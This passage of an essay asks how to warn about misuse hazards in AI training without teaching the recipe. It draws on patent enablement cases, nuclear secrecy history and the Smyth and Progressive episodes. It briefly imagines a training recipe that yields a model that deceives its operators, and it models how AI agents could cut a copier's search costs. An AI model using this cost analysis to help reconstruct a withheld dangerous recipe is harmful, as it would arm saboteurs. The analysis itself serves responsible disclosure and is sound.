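As a check, the researchers looked at orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. The patent office did not then publish applications before granting a patent, so such short orders concealed nothing extra. The researchers also found a large loss of citations from inventors more than 500 kilometres away, but no clear loss from those nearer. Nearby inventors may share the same knowledge and work on the same problems without needing to read the patent.

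Some of the missing work may be hidden, because a follow-on invention can receive its own secrecy order or its inventor may never apply for a patent. But De Rassenfosse and colleagues found similar losses among companies that had never received an order, so hidden work is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Economists count fewer follow-on inventions as a loss, but a security official might see preventing some of them as the purpose of the order. If an invention is dangerous, it is good that fewer people build on it, unless they would have built a defence. Citations don't distinguish better weapons from better defences, so neither study can show whether an order did more good than harm.

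The cost to individual inventors is even harder to measure. The Damnjanovics, who lost their free-speech claim over a device to protect aircraft from missiles, settled with the government for $63,000 in December 2015. The invention may have been worth much more or much less than that.

### What the figures leave out

The Federation of American Scientists noted that the annual figures lack a "figure of merit", a measure that would confirm whether the orders were justified. Measuring how often orders prevented harm would require knowing who would otherwise have used each invention and what they would have done with it. Agencies may have estimated this for particular cases, but the published totals include no such estimates.

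The patent office could more easily find out how often other people arrived at a secret invention on their own. A second inventor's application goes through the same screening as the first, so the office could count the applications that overlap with one already under an order and publish the number without revealing any design. A high count would be a strong argument against relying on secrecy, because more people would be discovering the hazard whether or not anyone warned them. A low count would be harder to interpret, since some inventors publish abroad or never apply.

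There is almost no record of whether anyone received a useful warning. The closest figure is the patent office's estimate of 20 petitions a year to disclose a secret invention or modify an order. That estimate leaves out people who hear about an invention under a general permit or a Type I order, and it includes petitions that have nothing to do with safety. A successful petition also normally lets the holder share the invention itself. The published figures have no category for people who learned only that a danger existed.

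## When does a description teach?

Patent law has secrecy orders, which control who may read a description of an invention, and a test for how much the description teaches. Someone writing a warning about a misuse hazard wants to fail the test that inventors try to pass. Judges have argued for well over a century about what a reader can do with incomplete instructions, and much of their reasoning applies to warnings.

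### What a patent has to explain

A US patent contains a specification, which describes the invention, and a set of claims, which define what the owner can stop other people from making or using. Section 112(a) of Title 35 of the U.S. Code requires inventors to explain, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", how to make and use the invention, so that anyone skilled in the field can do so. This is the enablement requirement. The same sentence also requires a written description, which has to show that the applicant really invented what the patent claims, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026).

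The skilled reader is an imaginary figure whom lawyers call the "person having ordinary skill in the art", or PHOSITA. *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA* (Holbrook and Janis, 2024) likens this figure to the "reasonable person" in other areas of law. The reader may have to do some experiments, and under a 1916 Supreme Court decision the description fails only if that experimentation is undue or unreasonable. The USPTO examiners' manual confirms that this is still the standard (*The Enablement Requirement*, 2013).

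Inventors can therefore leave out a lot. They don't need to explain what is already well known in the field, and preferably shouldn't. They don't need to describe a perfected product, give an example, or even have built the invention. When Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, nobody had made one, and a court held in 1987 that this alone was no reason to refuse him.

Under these rules, it is hard to make a warning safe by trimming it. Cutting the textbook steps removes nothing a skilled reader needs. A researcher's untested guess about a dangerous training recipe can also teach as much as a report of a completed experiment, if the guess is right.

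### The eight Wands factors

Courts decide whether experimentation is undue by weighing eight factors from *In re Wands* (1988), a decision of the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals. Jack Wands and two colleagues had applied for a patent on a test for hepatitis B that used a particular type of antibody, a protein that binds to a target. To make such antibodies, a laboratory immunises mice, fuses their immune cells with tumour cells, and screens the hybrid cells for ones that produce the right antibody. The patent office refused the application because it thought readers would have to do too much screening.

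Both sides accepted the same data. The inventors had produced 143 promising cell lines, fully analysed nine, and found four that met the claims. The patent office counted four successes out of 143, or 2.8%. Wands counted four out of nine, or 44%, because the other 134 were frozen and had not been fully analysed. The court agreed with Wands, noting that the patent office's method would make inventors' results look less predictable simply because they had saved more cells. It also said that even 2.8% would not have settled the case, since no numerical cutoff exists. People in this field expected to screen many failures, and the methods were well known. Judge Pauline Newman dissented on this point because she thought four examples were too few to support such broad claims.

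The table lists the factors in the court's order and applies each to a training recipe.

| Factor | Plain meaning | For a training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | How much trial work remains after reading | How many training runs the reader still needs |
| Direction or guidance | How far the text narrows that work | Whether the text identifies the choices that matter |
| Working examples | Whether the inventor reports a version that worked | Whether the text describes a run that produced the effect |
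| Nature of the invention | What kind of thing it is | Whether one change causes the effect or several must combine |
| State of the prior art | What people have already published | Which related papers, datasets and code are public |
| Skill in the field | What typical practitioners can do | What an engineer can do, including with AI tools |
| Predictability | Whether people can foresee the result of a change | Whether a result on one model carries over to another |
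| Breadth of the claims | How much the patent covers | Whether the reader wants any dangerous model or a particular one |

An examiner has to weigh all the evidence and can't reject a description on one factor alone. Many trials may therefore be acceptable if they are routine. Machine-learning researchers often train many variants of a model and discard most of them, so a court would probably accept considerable trial and error in their field.

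Some inventions can't be taught in words alone. If an invention depends on a rare microbe or cell line, the inventor may have to deposit a sample in a public collection. Wands had deposited one cell line, but the court held that the written description was enough, because readers could make suitable cells from mice and other materials anyone could obtain. Likewise, withholding the dataset in a training recipe protects the recipe only if readers can't assemble a good enough substitute from the description.

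### Amgen and the hunting licence

The Supreme Court returned to enablement in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), which also concerned antibodies. According to the USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), Amgen had claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of the protein PCSK9 and stops it from attaching to a cholesterol receptor. The specification gave the exact sequences of 26 antibodies, but the claims covered millions.

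Amgen argued that scientists could find the remaining antibodies by following its "roadmap" for generating and testing candidates, or by replacing parts of the known antibodies with similar parts. The justices unanimously disagreed. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Circuit's Amgen Decision* (2023) quotes them calling these methods "little more than two research assignments" and describing a patent that leaves scientists to painstaking trial and error as "a hunting license".

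The more an inventor claims, the more the inventor must enable. A patent need not describe every member of a class. A few examples may be enough if the inventor also discloses "some general quality" that runs through the class and makes its members suitable for the purpose. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Circuit's Decision Amgen v. Sanofi* notes that enablement is not measured by the total effort of making every member. Amgen's problem was that readers had no reliable way to get from the 26 antibodies to the others.

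A warning can fail to enable a whole class of training and still teach one dangerous recipe. If a warning names a class and leaves readers to search through it, a court following *Amgen* would probably find that it did not enable the class. But Amgen lost because it had claimed the whole class. Under the patent office's guidance, one working example enables at least that example, and someone who wants a dangerous model may need only one.

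An explanation of why a class of training is dangerous helps developers recognise other recipes in that class, including untested ones. A malicious reader can use the same explanation to design such recipes.

### The lower bar for earlier texts

Enablement also matters when someone challenges a patent by citing an earlier publication. If a single earlier text discloses everything in a claim, it "anticipates" the claim and the patent is invalid. The earlier text must be enabling, but the standard is much lower than for a patent.

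The Federal Circuit explained the difference in *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), a dispute over guide RNAs, the molecules that direct the gene-editing tool CRISPR to its target. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Requirements for Whether a Prior Art Reference Is Enabling* reports that an earlier text has to enable only one version of the claimed invention. Courts also presume that such texts are enabling. In this case the earlier text contained one example of a suitable sequence and a statement that it would work, which the judges accepted as enough. *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025), on the patent law blog Patently-O, criticises the result because a speculative text still counts fully against a later patent under this approach, even if the speculation proves fundamentally wrong.

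Each standard suits its purpose. A patent owner who wants to control a whole class should have to teach the whole class, while a rival who wants to defeat the patent only has to show that the public already had part of it. Someone writing a warning should use the lower standard, because the danger begins as soon as a reader can make one version.

Even naming a class can sometimes disclose a member of it. According to the legal blog IP Update, the Federal Circuit held in *Incept v. Palette* (2023) that an earlier description of a class anticipated a claim to one specific member.

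### Advice against doing something can still explain how

An earlier text can anticipate an invention even if its author recommends against it. The Federal Circuit's *Celeritas Technologies v. Rockwell International* (1998) concerned a way to send data faster over analogue mobile phone networks. These networks boosted the high frequencies of a call before transmission to reduce hiss, and a circuit then clipped the strongest signals. Clipping barely affected speech but badly degraded data. In 1993 Michael Dolan applied for a patent on a device that turned down the high frequencies before the network boosted them, a technique called de-emphasis.

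Two years earlier, the Telebit Corporation had published an article describing a simulation of the same technique. The article concluded that de-emphasis would cause severe interference in a single-carrier signal, the kind Dolan used, and might be feasible only for signals with several carriers. Dolan's company, Celeritas, argued that the article had steered engineers away from his invention. The court held that the patent was invalid and that this argument was irrelevant, because an earlier text is "no less anticipatory if, after disclosing the invention, the reference then disparages it".

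Discouragement does matter to obviousness, a separate ground for refusing or cancelling a patent. Perritt (2026) explains in *Flash of Inspiration* that an invention can be obvious if a skilled person would have been motivated to combine things already known and would reasonably have expected success. An earlier text that discourages the combination weakens the case for obviousness, and lawyers say that such a text "teaches away" from the invention. The patent owner in *Incept* lost on obviousness partly because the earlier work had not disparaged the invention and so had not taught away from it.

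Courts distinguish a reader's motivation from the reader's ability. Telling people not to use a training recipe can change whether they want to use it, but it doesn't make them less able to. When the hazard is misuse, the warning can even encourage use. "Never train a model this way, because it will deceive its operators" discourages most developers, but it gives a saboteur a reason to try the recipe.

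In *Celeritas*, Rockwell was not liable for patent infringement but still owed $57.7 million for breach of contract, because Celeritas had shown Rockwell's engineers unpublished technical details in confidence. The jury found that the confidential technology had given Rockwell a 21-month head start. So a published text may disclose an invention in the legal sense and still leave a capable company with many months of work.

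The other fact, which points the opposite way, is that another company was already selling a modem that used de-emphasis. Rockwell argued that any competent engineer could have taken one apart and found the technique. Dolan testified that an engineer would have needed to know what to look for and to have a spectrum analyser, which most of the engineers he talked to did not own. The court accepted that the technique was not "readily ascertainable". A dangerous training recipe could be similarly hidden in public papers or code until people learn from a warning what to look for.

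### How a warning can fail the test on purpose

A warning about a misuse hazard should leave the most capable reader who is likely to want a dangerous model unable to produce even one with its help, short of an unreasonable amount of experimentation. Experts who would have found the recipe anyway are less of a concern, because the warning gives them little.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) points out that when an AI system invents something by a process that people can't follow, the patent may describe a successful outcome but omit the steps or settings needed to repeat it. That omission would be a defect in a patent, but it is close to ideal in a warning about a misuse hazard.

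Missing steps provide more protection when the possibilities multiply quickly. In *In re Starrett* (2023), another case in the USPTO's guidelines, an inventor's claim to a computer system for telepathic communication contained 47 "or" clauses. Two options at each of 47 points give 2<sup>47</sup> combinations, which matches the appeal board's count of more than 140 trillion possible versions. The Federal Circuit upheld the rejection of the claim.

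### The cost of filling in what a warning leaves out

To make the trade-off easier to calculate, suppose a training recipe involves five choices, such as the source of the data and the length of training, with ten options each. That gives 100,000 combinations. Assume that only one produces the dangerous result, and that training and testing a model costs $500 for each combination.

| Choices that the warning fixes | Combinations left | Cost of trying them all | Share of all combinations that a careful developer must avoid |
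|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $50 million | 100% |
| 1 | 10,000 | $5 million | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 100 | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10 | $5,000 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 | $500 | 0.001% |

These are the maximum costs of a search. Someone trying combinations in random order would, on average, find the right one about halfway through, so the expected cost after a warning that specifies three choices would be about $25,000.

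Each extra detail helps both the copier and the careful developer, but the developer gains less each time. The first detail frees 90% of all combinations for the developer, while the fourth frees only another 0.09%. Every detail cuts the copier's work by a factor of ten. The author should therefore stop adding detail once the remaining class is small enough that developers will willingly avoid it. In this example, that might be after specifying one or two choices, or later if the class includes combinations that everybody wants.

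The table also assumes a blind search, in which every failure looks the same. Real searches are often easier. Suppose the model shows a little of the effect whenever one of the five choices is right. The copier can then settle each choice separately, in at most ten trials each, or 50 for all five.

Prior knowledge also shortens the search. Suppose an expert can rule out seven of the ten options for each of the five choices before starting. Three options remain for each choice, so a blind search without a warning takes at most 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, trials.

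| How the copier searches | No warning | Warning fixes three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 100,000 trials, $50 million | 100 trials, $50,000 |
| With prior knowledge | 243 trials, $121,500 | 9 trials, $4,500 |
| With signs of partial success | 50 trials, $25,000 | 20 trials, $10,000 |
| With both | 15 trials, $7,500 | 6 trials, $3,000 |

The same warning cuts the work of a blind search by a factor of a thousand, but that of a search with signs of partial success by a factor of only two and a half. A copier who has those signs and no warning can even need less work than one who has the warning and no signs. So whoever finds a hazard should try to learn whether the effect appears gradually before deciding what to withhold. If it does, secrecy about the recipe protects little and a fuller warning does less additional harm. But the copier still has to know that the effect is worth looking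 for, and may learn that from the warning.

A test for the effect can also supply the missing signal. If a published test gives a score from 0 to 100, a copier can use it to see whether each change is an improvement. A yes-or-no test that detects only the finished effect is less useful to a copier, but also less useful to a developer who hopes to catch the problem early.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the totals. If ten of the last 100 combinations worked instead of one, a blind search would take about nine trials on average. Copiers might also save money by experimenting on smaller models. But identical fine-tuning can make one snapshot of a model worse and another slightly safer, so results from a smaller model may not hold for the model the copier wants.

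### Where patent law is the wrong guide

A court judges a patent's description by what an ordinary practitioner could have done with it on the day the inventor filed. In *Wands* that meant using the skills and methods of 1980. Anyone writing a warning has the much harder task of predicting what future readers could do with it. The warning remains available for years, and its most dangerous reader may be an expert with tools that do not exist yet.

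A court decides only whether a description taught the invention, yes or no. It might find that a $50 million search and a $500,000 search were both unreasonable, and so conclude that neither description taught the invention, even though far more people can afford the second search. An author needs to estimate how much the search would cost and who could pay for it. The Wands factors help mainly as a list of what to include in that estimate.

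In patent law, the source of the missing knowledge also matters. In *Wyeth v. AstraZeneca*, decided in July 2026, the patents covered giving cancer patients a daily dose of a drug. According to IP Update's *In vitro data, broad dosage ranges fail to enable patient-treatment claims*, the specification contained laboratory data and very broad dose ranges, some above what a patient could tolerate. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification* (2026) reports the Federal Circuit's view that a skilled reader's knowledge can play an important role but "may not provide the only means to enable" the disputed parts of the claims.

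That rule makes sense for patents, since inventors should not get credit for what their readers already knew, but it would be a poor rule for warnings. If an expert can build something dangerous by combining a vague warning with private knowledge, the danger is the same even though the expert supplied the crucial part. A warning could therefore fail enablement for the reason in *Wyeth* and still give an expert the remaining information they needed.

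### When AI does the experimenting

Judges have usually thought of experimentation as slow work done by people, such as the "painstaking" search in *Amgen*. That assumption is less reliable now that AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Perritt argues that AI is good at methodical experimentation, which he associates with Thomas Edison, but can't have the sudden flashes of insight he associates with Nikola Tesla. He draws this distinction to defend patents against the prospect that AI will make every invention obvious. The distinction offers less reassurance to someone writing a warning, because even if Perritt is right, the warning may supply the insight and leave only the methodical work, which he thinks AI does well.

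Courts have begun to give the imaginary skilled reader better tools. Ni (2026), in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, reports that in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) the Federal Circuit accepted a skilled person with access to machine-learning algorithms. Ni writes about drug discovery, where proposals for updating the standard include imagining a skilled machine or a person with the best model available in the field. One obstacle is that AI systems are often opaque and hard to reproduce, so nobody can easily say which model is typical.

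Someone writing a warning can avoid that problem by considering the best model a likely reader could use, even if it isn't typical. These proposals mostly concern obviousness, but enablement depends on the same imaginary person. If courts assume that person has strong AI tools, shorter descriptions should count as teaching.

AI agents could also reduce a copier's labour. In the invented example, a warning that settles three choices leaves the copier with 100 trials to run. If each took a person three hours to set up, watch and assess, the search would take 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. That would deter many people who could afford the $50,000 for computing. Agents that did even half of the work would remove much of the deterrent.

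AI may also reduce the number of trials. If an agent chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the $50,000 search would cost $25,000. If better agents halved the number four more times, the cost would fall below $1,600.

But that calculation can't hold for a completely blind search. If only one combination works and failures reveal nothing, no researcher can do better than try the combinations in random order. AI can reduce the number of trials only by using prior knowledge or noticing signs of partial success. The second table is therefore a better guide than repeated halving. An AI agent can help an inexperienced copier search as an expert would, but even an expert needs some minimum number of trials.

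An author could test a draft warning on a strong AI agent instead of an imagined reader, by running the agent in a secure setting and counting the trials it needs to reproduce the result. If the agent succeeds in a few trials, the draft reveals too much. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better agent may read the published warning a few months later.

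## How did nuclear secrecy deal with people who needed a safety warning?

A warning can also be dangerous if it explains too little. During the Second World War, the US Army's secrecy rules kept workers at a uranium plant from learning the physics they needed to avoid a deadly accident. The Army eventually let a physicist teach them. After the war, the government tried to tell everyone which nuclear subjects were off limits without revealing what it knew about them, and sometimes gave secrets away by doing so.

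### The danger at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project limited the information its sites could share. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the atomic bomb, while factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare explosive form of uranium, from the common form. Even the project's laboratories needed formal agreements on what they could discuss with each other. A June 1943 agreement allowed named scientists at Los Alamos and Chicago to exchange facts about the chemistry and some nuclear properties of their materials, but not about the design of weapons or reactors.

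Most people at Oak Ridge knew little about their work except that it was secret. According to *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2006), Wilcox, a young chemist, worked under threat of imprisonment with uranium known only by its codename, "Tuballoy". He knew the law restricted him, but he could not have learned from the codename or the threat what made the material dangerous.

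In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, a junior physicist at Los Alamos at the time, describes how his colleague Emilio Segrè discovered the danger. The staff at Oak Ridge kept measuring uranium-235 incorrectly, and Segrè insisted on going to see why, though the Army objected. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would. He asked whether it would explode, which had not occurred to them.

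When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough uranium-235 is close together, the reaction keeps itself going. Such a reaction in a tank would be much weaker than a bomb, but its radiation could kill people nearby. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and judged that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. According to Feynman, the dangerous amount in water was about a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb.

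### Why rules were not enough

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Segrè to note every place in the plant where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be brought together. One group studied uranium in solution, and the other, under Feynman, studied dry powder in boxes. The man who was supposed to deliver the results caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead.

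Oppenheimer gave Feynman a list of technically able people who had to attend the meeting. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant". They attended, but a lieutenant passed on a colonel's instruction to tell them only what to do, not how neutrons work. Feynman answered that nobody could "obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works", and repeated Oppenheimer's threat. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed to let Feynman explain.

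By Feynman's account, one officer made the decision on the spot. The scientists had leverage because the Army needed the plant and only they could vouch for its safety.

Feynman's inspection of the plant supports his argument. Segrè had noticed many boxes stored in one room but had missed others on the far side of the same wall. If the Army had only limited the number of boxes in each room, workers could have obeyed the rule in both rooms and still put too much uranium close together, because neutrons can pass through a wall. Someone who knew the reason for the rule might have spotted the problem.

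At the meeting Feynman explained that the material had to be kept apart, that slow neutrons were more effective than fast ones, and that the metal cadmium absorbs neutrons. This was basic knowledge at Los Alamos, but his listeners had never heard it. He mentions no details of how to assemble a bomb. The Oak Ridge staff then formed groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning their plants.

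A few months later, engineers showed Feynman drawings of a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. He could not read the drawings, so he pointed at a symbol, unsure if it was a valve or a window, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that a stuck valve there would cause a dangerous build-up. Nobody at Los Alamos could have written a rule for that valve, since nobody there had seen the design. But the engineers had missed the problem too, even though they knew the physics.

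Feynman saw another benefit of explanation among the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, so the speedup wasn't due to the explanation alone. Still, the soldiers began to invent better methods, which is hard to do without knowing what the work is for.

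### How far the story holds up

Feynman told these stories long afterwards, to amuse people, and they make him look good. Dixon Callihan, a specialist in preventing such accidents, gave a different account in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (1985). He was confident that the designers of K-25, one of the Oak Ridge plants, had recognised the danger early and provided for it "within the limits of available knowledge".

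Both accounts may be right. Feynman does not name the plant he inspected, and people can recognise a hazard but get the amounts wrong, as the Army did. Callihan also recalled that a safety study began at K-25 in 1945 and led to experiments at Los Alamos in early 1946 under the physicist Louis Slotin.

Understanding a danger does not always prevent it. Slotin knew as much about chain reactions as almost anyone, but he died in May 1946 after his screwdriver slipped during an experiment. In 1958, uranium solution drained into a drum at Y-12, another Oak Ridge plant, and the resulting reaction exposed eight workers to radiation.

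The Army's fear of leaks was also reasonable. Los Alamos let its scientific staff attend a weekly talk that covered most of the laboratory's work, and one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. Speakers sometimes left out the numbers to make the talks less useful to an enemy. That precaution would not have worked at Oak Ridge, because the people at the plant needed the numbers.

Safety data took years to reach the public. The *Callihan NCS Document Inventory 2012* (2012), a catalogue of old safety reports, lists a January 1947 report from Y-12 on estimating limits for uranium solutions that remained secret until December 1956. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956) combined the experience of four nuclear sites, and the government first circulated it as a classified report. In 1958 officials released a safety report by Henry, Mallett and Newlon, *Basic Critical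 Mass Information and Its Application*, with the mark "(Deleted)", which normally means that reviewers had removed classified passages.

By then, officials had found that they could publish safety limits while withholding details of the plants. This worked partly because a safety limit can include a generous margin, and a worker who stays well below the dangerous amount does not need to know exactly what that amount is.

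### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The bill originally had a section called "Dissemination of Information". After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress renamed the section "Control of Information".

The Act created a category called Restricted Data. In the 1954 version, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have removed the data from the category. A new idea in these areas is secret as soon as someone has it, even if nobody has classified it and that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

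The 1954 Act also bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The bar is permanent, unlike a secrecy order, which may be followed by a patent once it ends.

A secrecy order notifies one patent applicant and leaves rival inventors uninformed. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone can learn in advance that bomb design is restricted, without officials having to draw attention to a particular design. This worked because the public had known since August 1945 that atomic bombs were possible, so a law against publishing their designs didn't reveal that fact. In 1940 the same law would have been a strong clue. A law that named an obscure class of AI training would likewise give readers a clue about what was possible.

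Broad categories also leave people unsure what they may publish. This often happened to scientists in the early years of nuclear secrecy, when officials declassified little. Critics urged the government to list in detail the subjects that were *not* restricted. This was sensible, because such a list can leave out subjects close to the sensitive ones and so reveal little about where the danger begins.

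A person can even create a secret from public information and then not be allowed to share it. In 1976 John Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using published sources, and the government classified his work.

Officials have softened the secrecy rule for new ways of separating uranium. Researchers can work openly on most such methods until one shows a "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of nuclear material. But if researchers suddenly stop discussing a promising project, outsiders may guess that it has started to work.

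The Act also gives notice of a legal restriction, not of a danger. A factory worker could know that uranium was a restricted subject without knowing that it was dangerous to store too much of it in one tank. In 1980 the civil liberties campaigner Aryeh Neier warned that officials could use the born-secret rule to suppress reports of nuclear accidents and contamination.

### The Smyth Report

Before Congress passed the Act, the government published an example of what people could say. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Army released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it in 1944.

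Groves, Smyth and the scientific adviser Richard Tolman agreed that the book could include a fact if it was essential to understanding the project, if people already knew it or could deduce it, or if it had no bearing on making bombs. The civilian scientists wanted voters to understand the new weapon, while the Army wanted to limit what people could disclose. In the foreword, Groves warned of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more without permission. Thousands of people who had worked on the project could now check the published book to see what they were allowed to discuss.

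Officials withheld technical details but released the broad outline, including which methods of producing bomb material had worked. Groves thought outsiders would soon learn the outline from newspapers anyway. Critics replied that the outline was the valuable part, because a country that knew which methods worked could find the details itself. They had a point, since a rival who knew which methods had succeeded could avoid spending years on those that had not. In Bostrom's terms, the outline was an idea hazard and the details were a data hazard.

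Such a boundary is hard to move after publication, as a passage on reactor "poisoning" shows. Poisoning occurs when by-products build up in a reactor, absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence revealing that an unforeseen effect of this kind had nearly prevented the large reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, from operating. Groves had considered the subject a borderline secret. The new edition that Princeton University Press published in September did not include the sentence.

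The missing sentence reappeared word for word in the Soviet translation, although the translators said that they had followed the Princeton edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet expert had examined the report in great detail and that the information was certainly compromised.

The evidence does not prove that the deletion drew attention to the secret, though people sometimes tell the story that way. The Soviet translators clearly had both versions, and anyone comparing them would have seen the change. But they may have started from the first edition and then updated it without wondering why the sentence had disappeared. The deletion was also inconsistent, since the British edition and a 1947 US government reprint both kept the sentence. It is safer to conclude that removing a sentence already in print did not hide it, and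 that the removal could have alerted a careful reader to its importance.

The sentence was partly an ordinary safety warning, because nobody wants a reactor to stall. But it would also save a rival time and trouble, which gave Groves reason to hesitate. Warning others about an accident hazard in AI training can help rivals in the same way. A company may want to keep quiet about a costly mistake, even one that nobody could misuse, so that competitors will repeat it.

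### What Flerov inferred from silence

Outsiders can infer a secret from the absence of publications. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. They had agreed to withhold such papers. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

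Flerov's reasoning was sound, but it is uncertain how much difference his letter made. Stalin's government already had a warning from British documents on the bomb, which Soviet spies had obtained in 1941.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Flerov had thought there was a 10% chance of a secret American project. The chance that papers would disappear might be 90% if the project existed and 5% if it didn't, since researchers in an active field rarely stop publishing for no reason. The chance of a secret project, given that the papers had disappeared, would then be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

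If the war had disrupted journals so badly that papers had a 50% chance of disappearing even without a secret project, the same calculation would put the chance of a secret project at only about 17%. Silence is informative when it is unusual, and the American physicists' silence stood out because they had published freely on fission until shortly before they stopped.

### The Progressive case

Officials can reveal more by objecting than by staying silent. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, asked the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had no security clearance and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. Over six months he visited weapons plants, interviewed staff with the Department of Energy's permission and worked out a design for a hydrogen bomb. When a congressman sent the department some of Morland's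 questions about plutonium, officials classified the questions.

A draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb, though none had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the government. The editors later sent their own copy for comment. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and in March 1979 they went to court to stop publication.

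Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public. One of their experts, Theodore Postol, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The failure of Rathjens's students suggests that deriving it was harder than Postol made it sound, at least for someone who did not know which clues to trust.

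To win, the government had to explain why the article was dangerous. In April, a group of scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, complained to a senator that public statements by the defence secretary and an expert witness had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct. They believed nobody could have established this from unclassified sources. Without the lawsuit, readers would have had to decide whether to believe a journalist with little scientific training, but the government's reaction gave them evidence that his design was substantially correct.

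The government then classified the scientists' letter, but copies were already circulating, and a student newspaper in California printed it in full in June. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter setting out his own design. When a Wisconsin newspaper published Hansen's letter in September, the government dropped its case, so no appeal court ruled on whether the restraint was constitutional.

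Morland's article came out in November. A month later he published corrections, which the attempt to suppress the article had helped him make. They drew on Hansen's letter and on a government report that a researcher had found on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library during the dispute.

It is harder to say what the government should have done. If it had ignored the draft, the magazine would have published a largely correct account, but fewer people would have read it and none would have had official confirmation that it was accurate. That would probably have been better, but officials could not be sure of it when they had to decide.

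### Why officials refuse to comment

The Department of Energy handles this problem with a standing "no comment" policy. People with access to nuclear secrets may not confirm or add to classified information that has appeared in public, or comment on its accuracy or on whether it is classified. A leak does not by itself declassify information.

The no-comment policy works only if officials apply it to false reports as well as true ones. If they denied every false account of a bomb design and declined to discuss every accurate one, readers would soon treat "no comment" as confirmation. If officials give the same answer either way, readers learn nothing from it, just as Flerov would have learned nothing from the missing fission papers if they had been equally likely to disappear with or without a secret project.

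A consistent no-comment policy can leave errors uncorrected. After a Soviet test in August 1953, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had exploded a true hydrogen bomb. American scientists knew that the device was less advanced, but secrecy prevented them from correcting the story. Likewise, if a published article gave a dangerously high limit for storing uranium, an official who followed the policy strictly could not point out the mistake. The department would need to publish correct safety advice separately, without mentioning the article.

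When officials want to stop publication, they have to tell the author or a judge what they object to, and the objection identifies the sensitive material.

AI companies would find the policy hard to adopt, because they often explain what went wrong in training. OpenAI, for example, published the cause of its goblins in detail. If a company that normally explains such things refused to explain one strange result, outsiders would have good reason to look at it more closely. To avoid giving such clues, the company would also have to refuse to explain many harmless results, and other developers would lose warnings they could safely have had.

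## How have governments named chemical and biological dangers while holding back details?

Nuclear officials could refuse to comment partly because few people outside the government handled bomb material. Dangerous chemicals and microbes are found in factories, hospitals and university laboratories around the world, so governments have had to warn far more people about them. Some warnings name a class of substances without explaining how to make any of them. Others describe a substance's effects without identifying it. In biology, scientists have also published alarming findings while restricting the details needed to repeat them.

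### Naming a class of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that member states comply. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules by the threat they pose and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals that factories produce in bulk.

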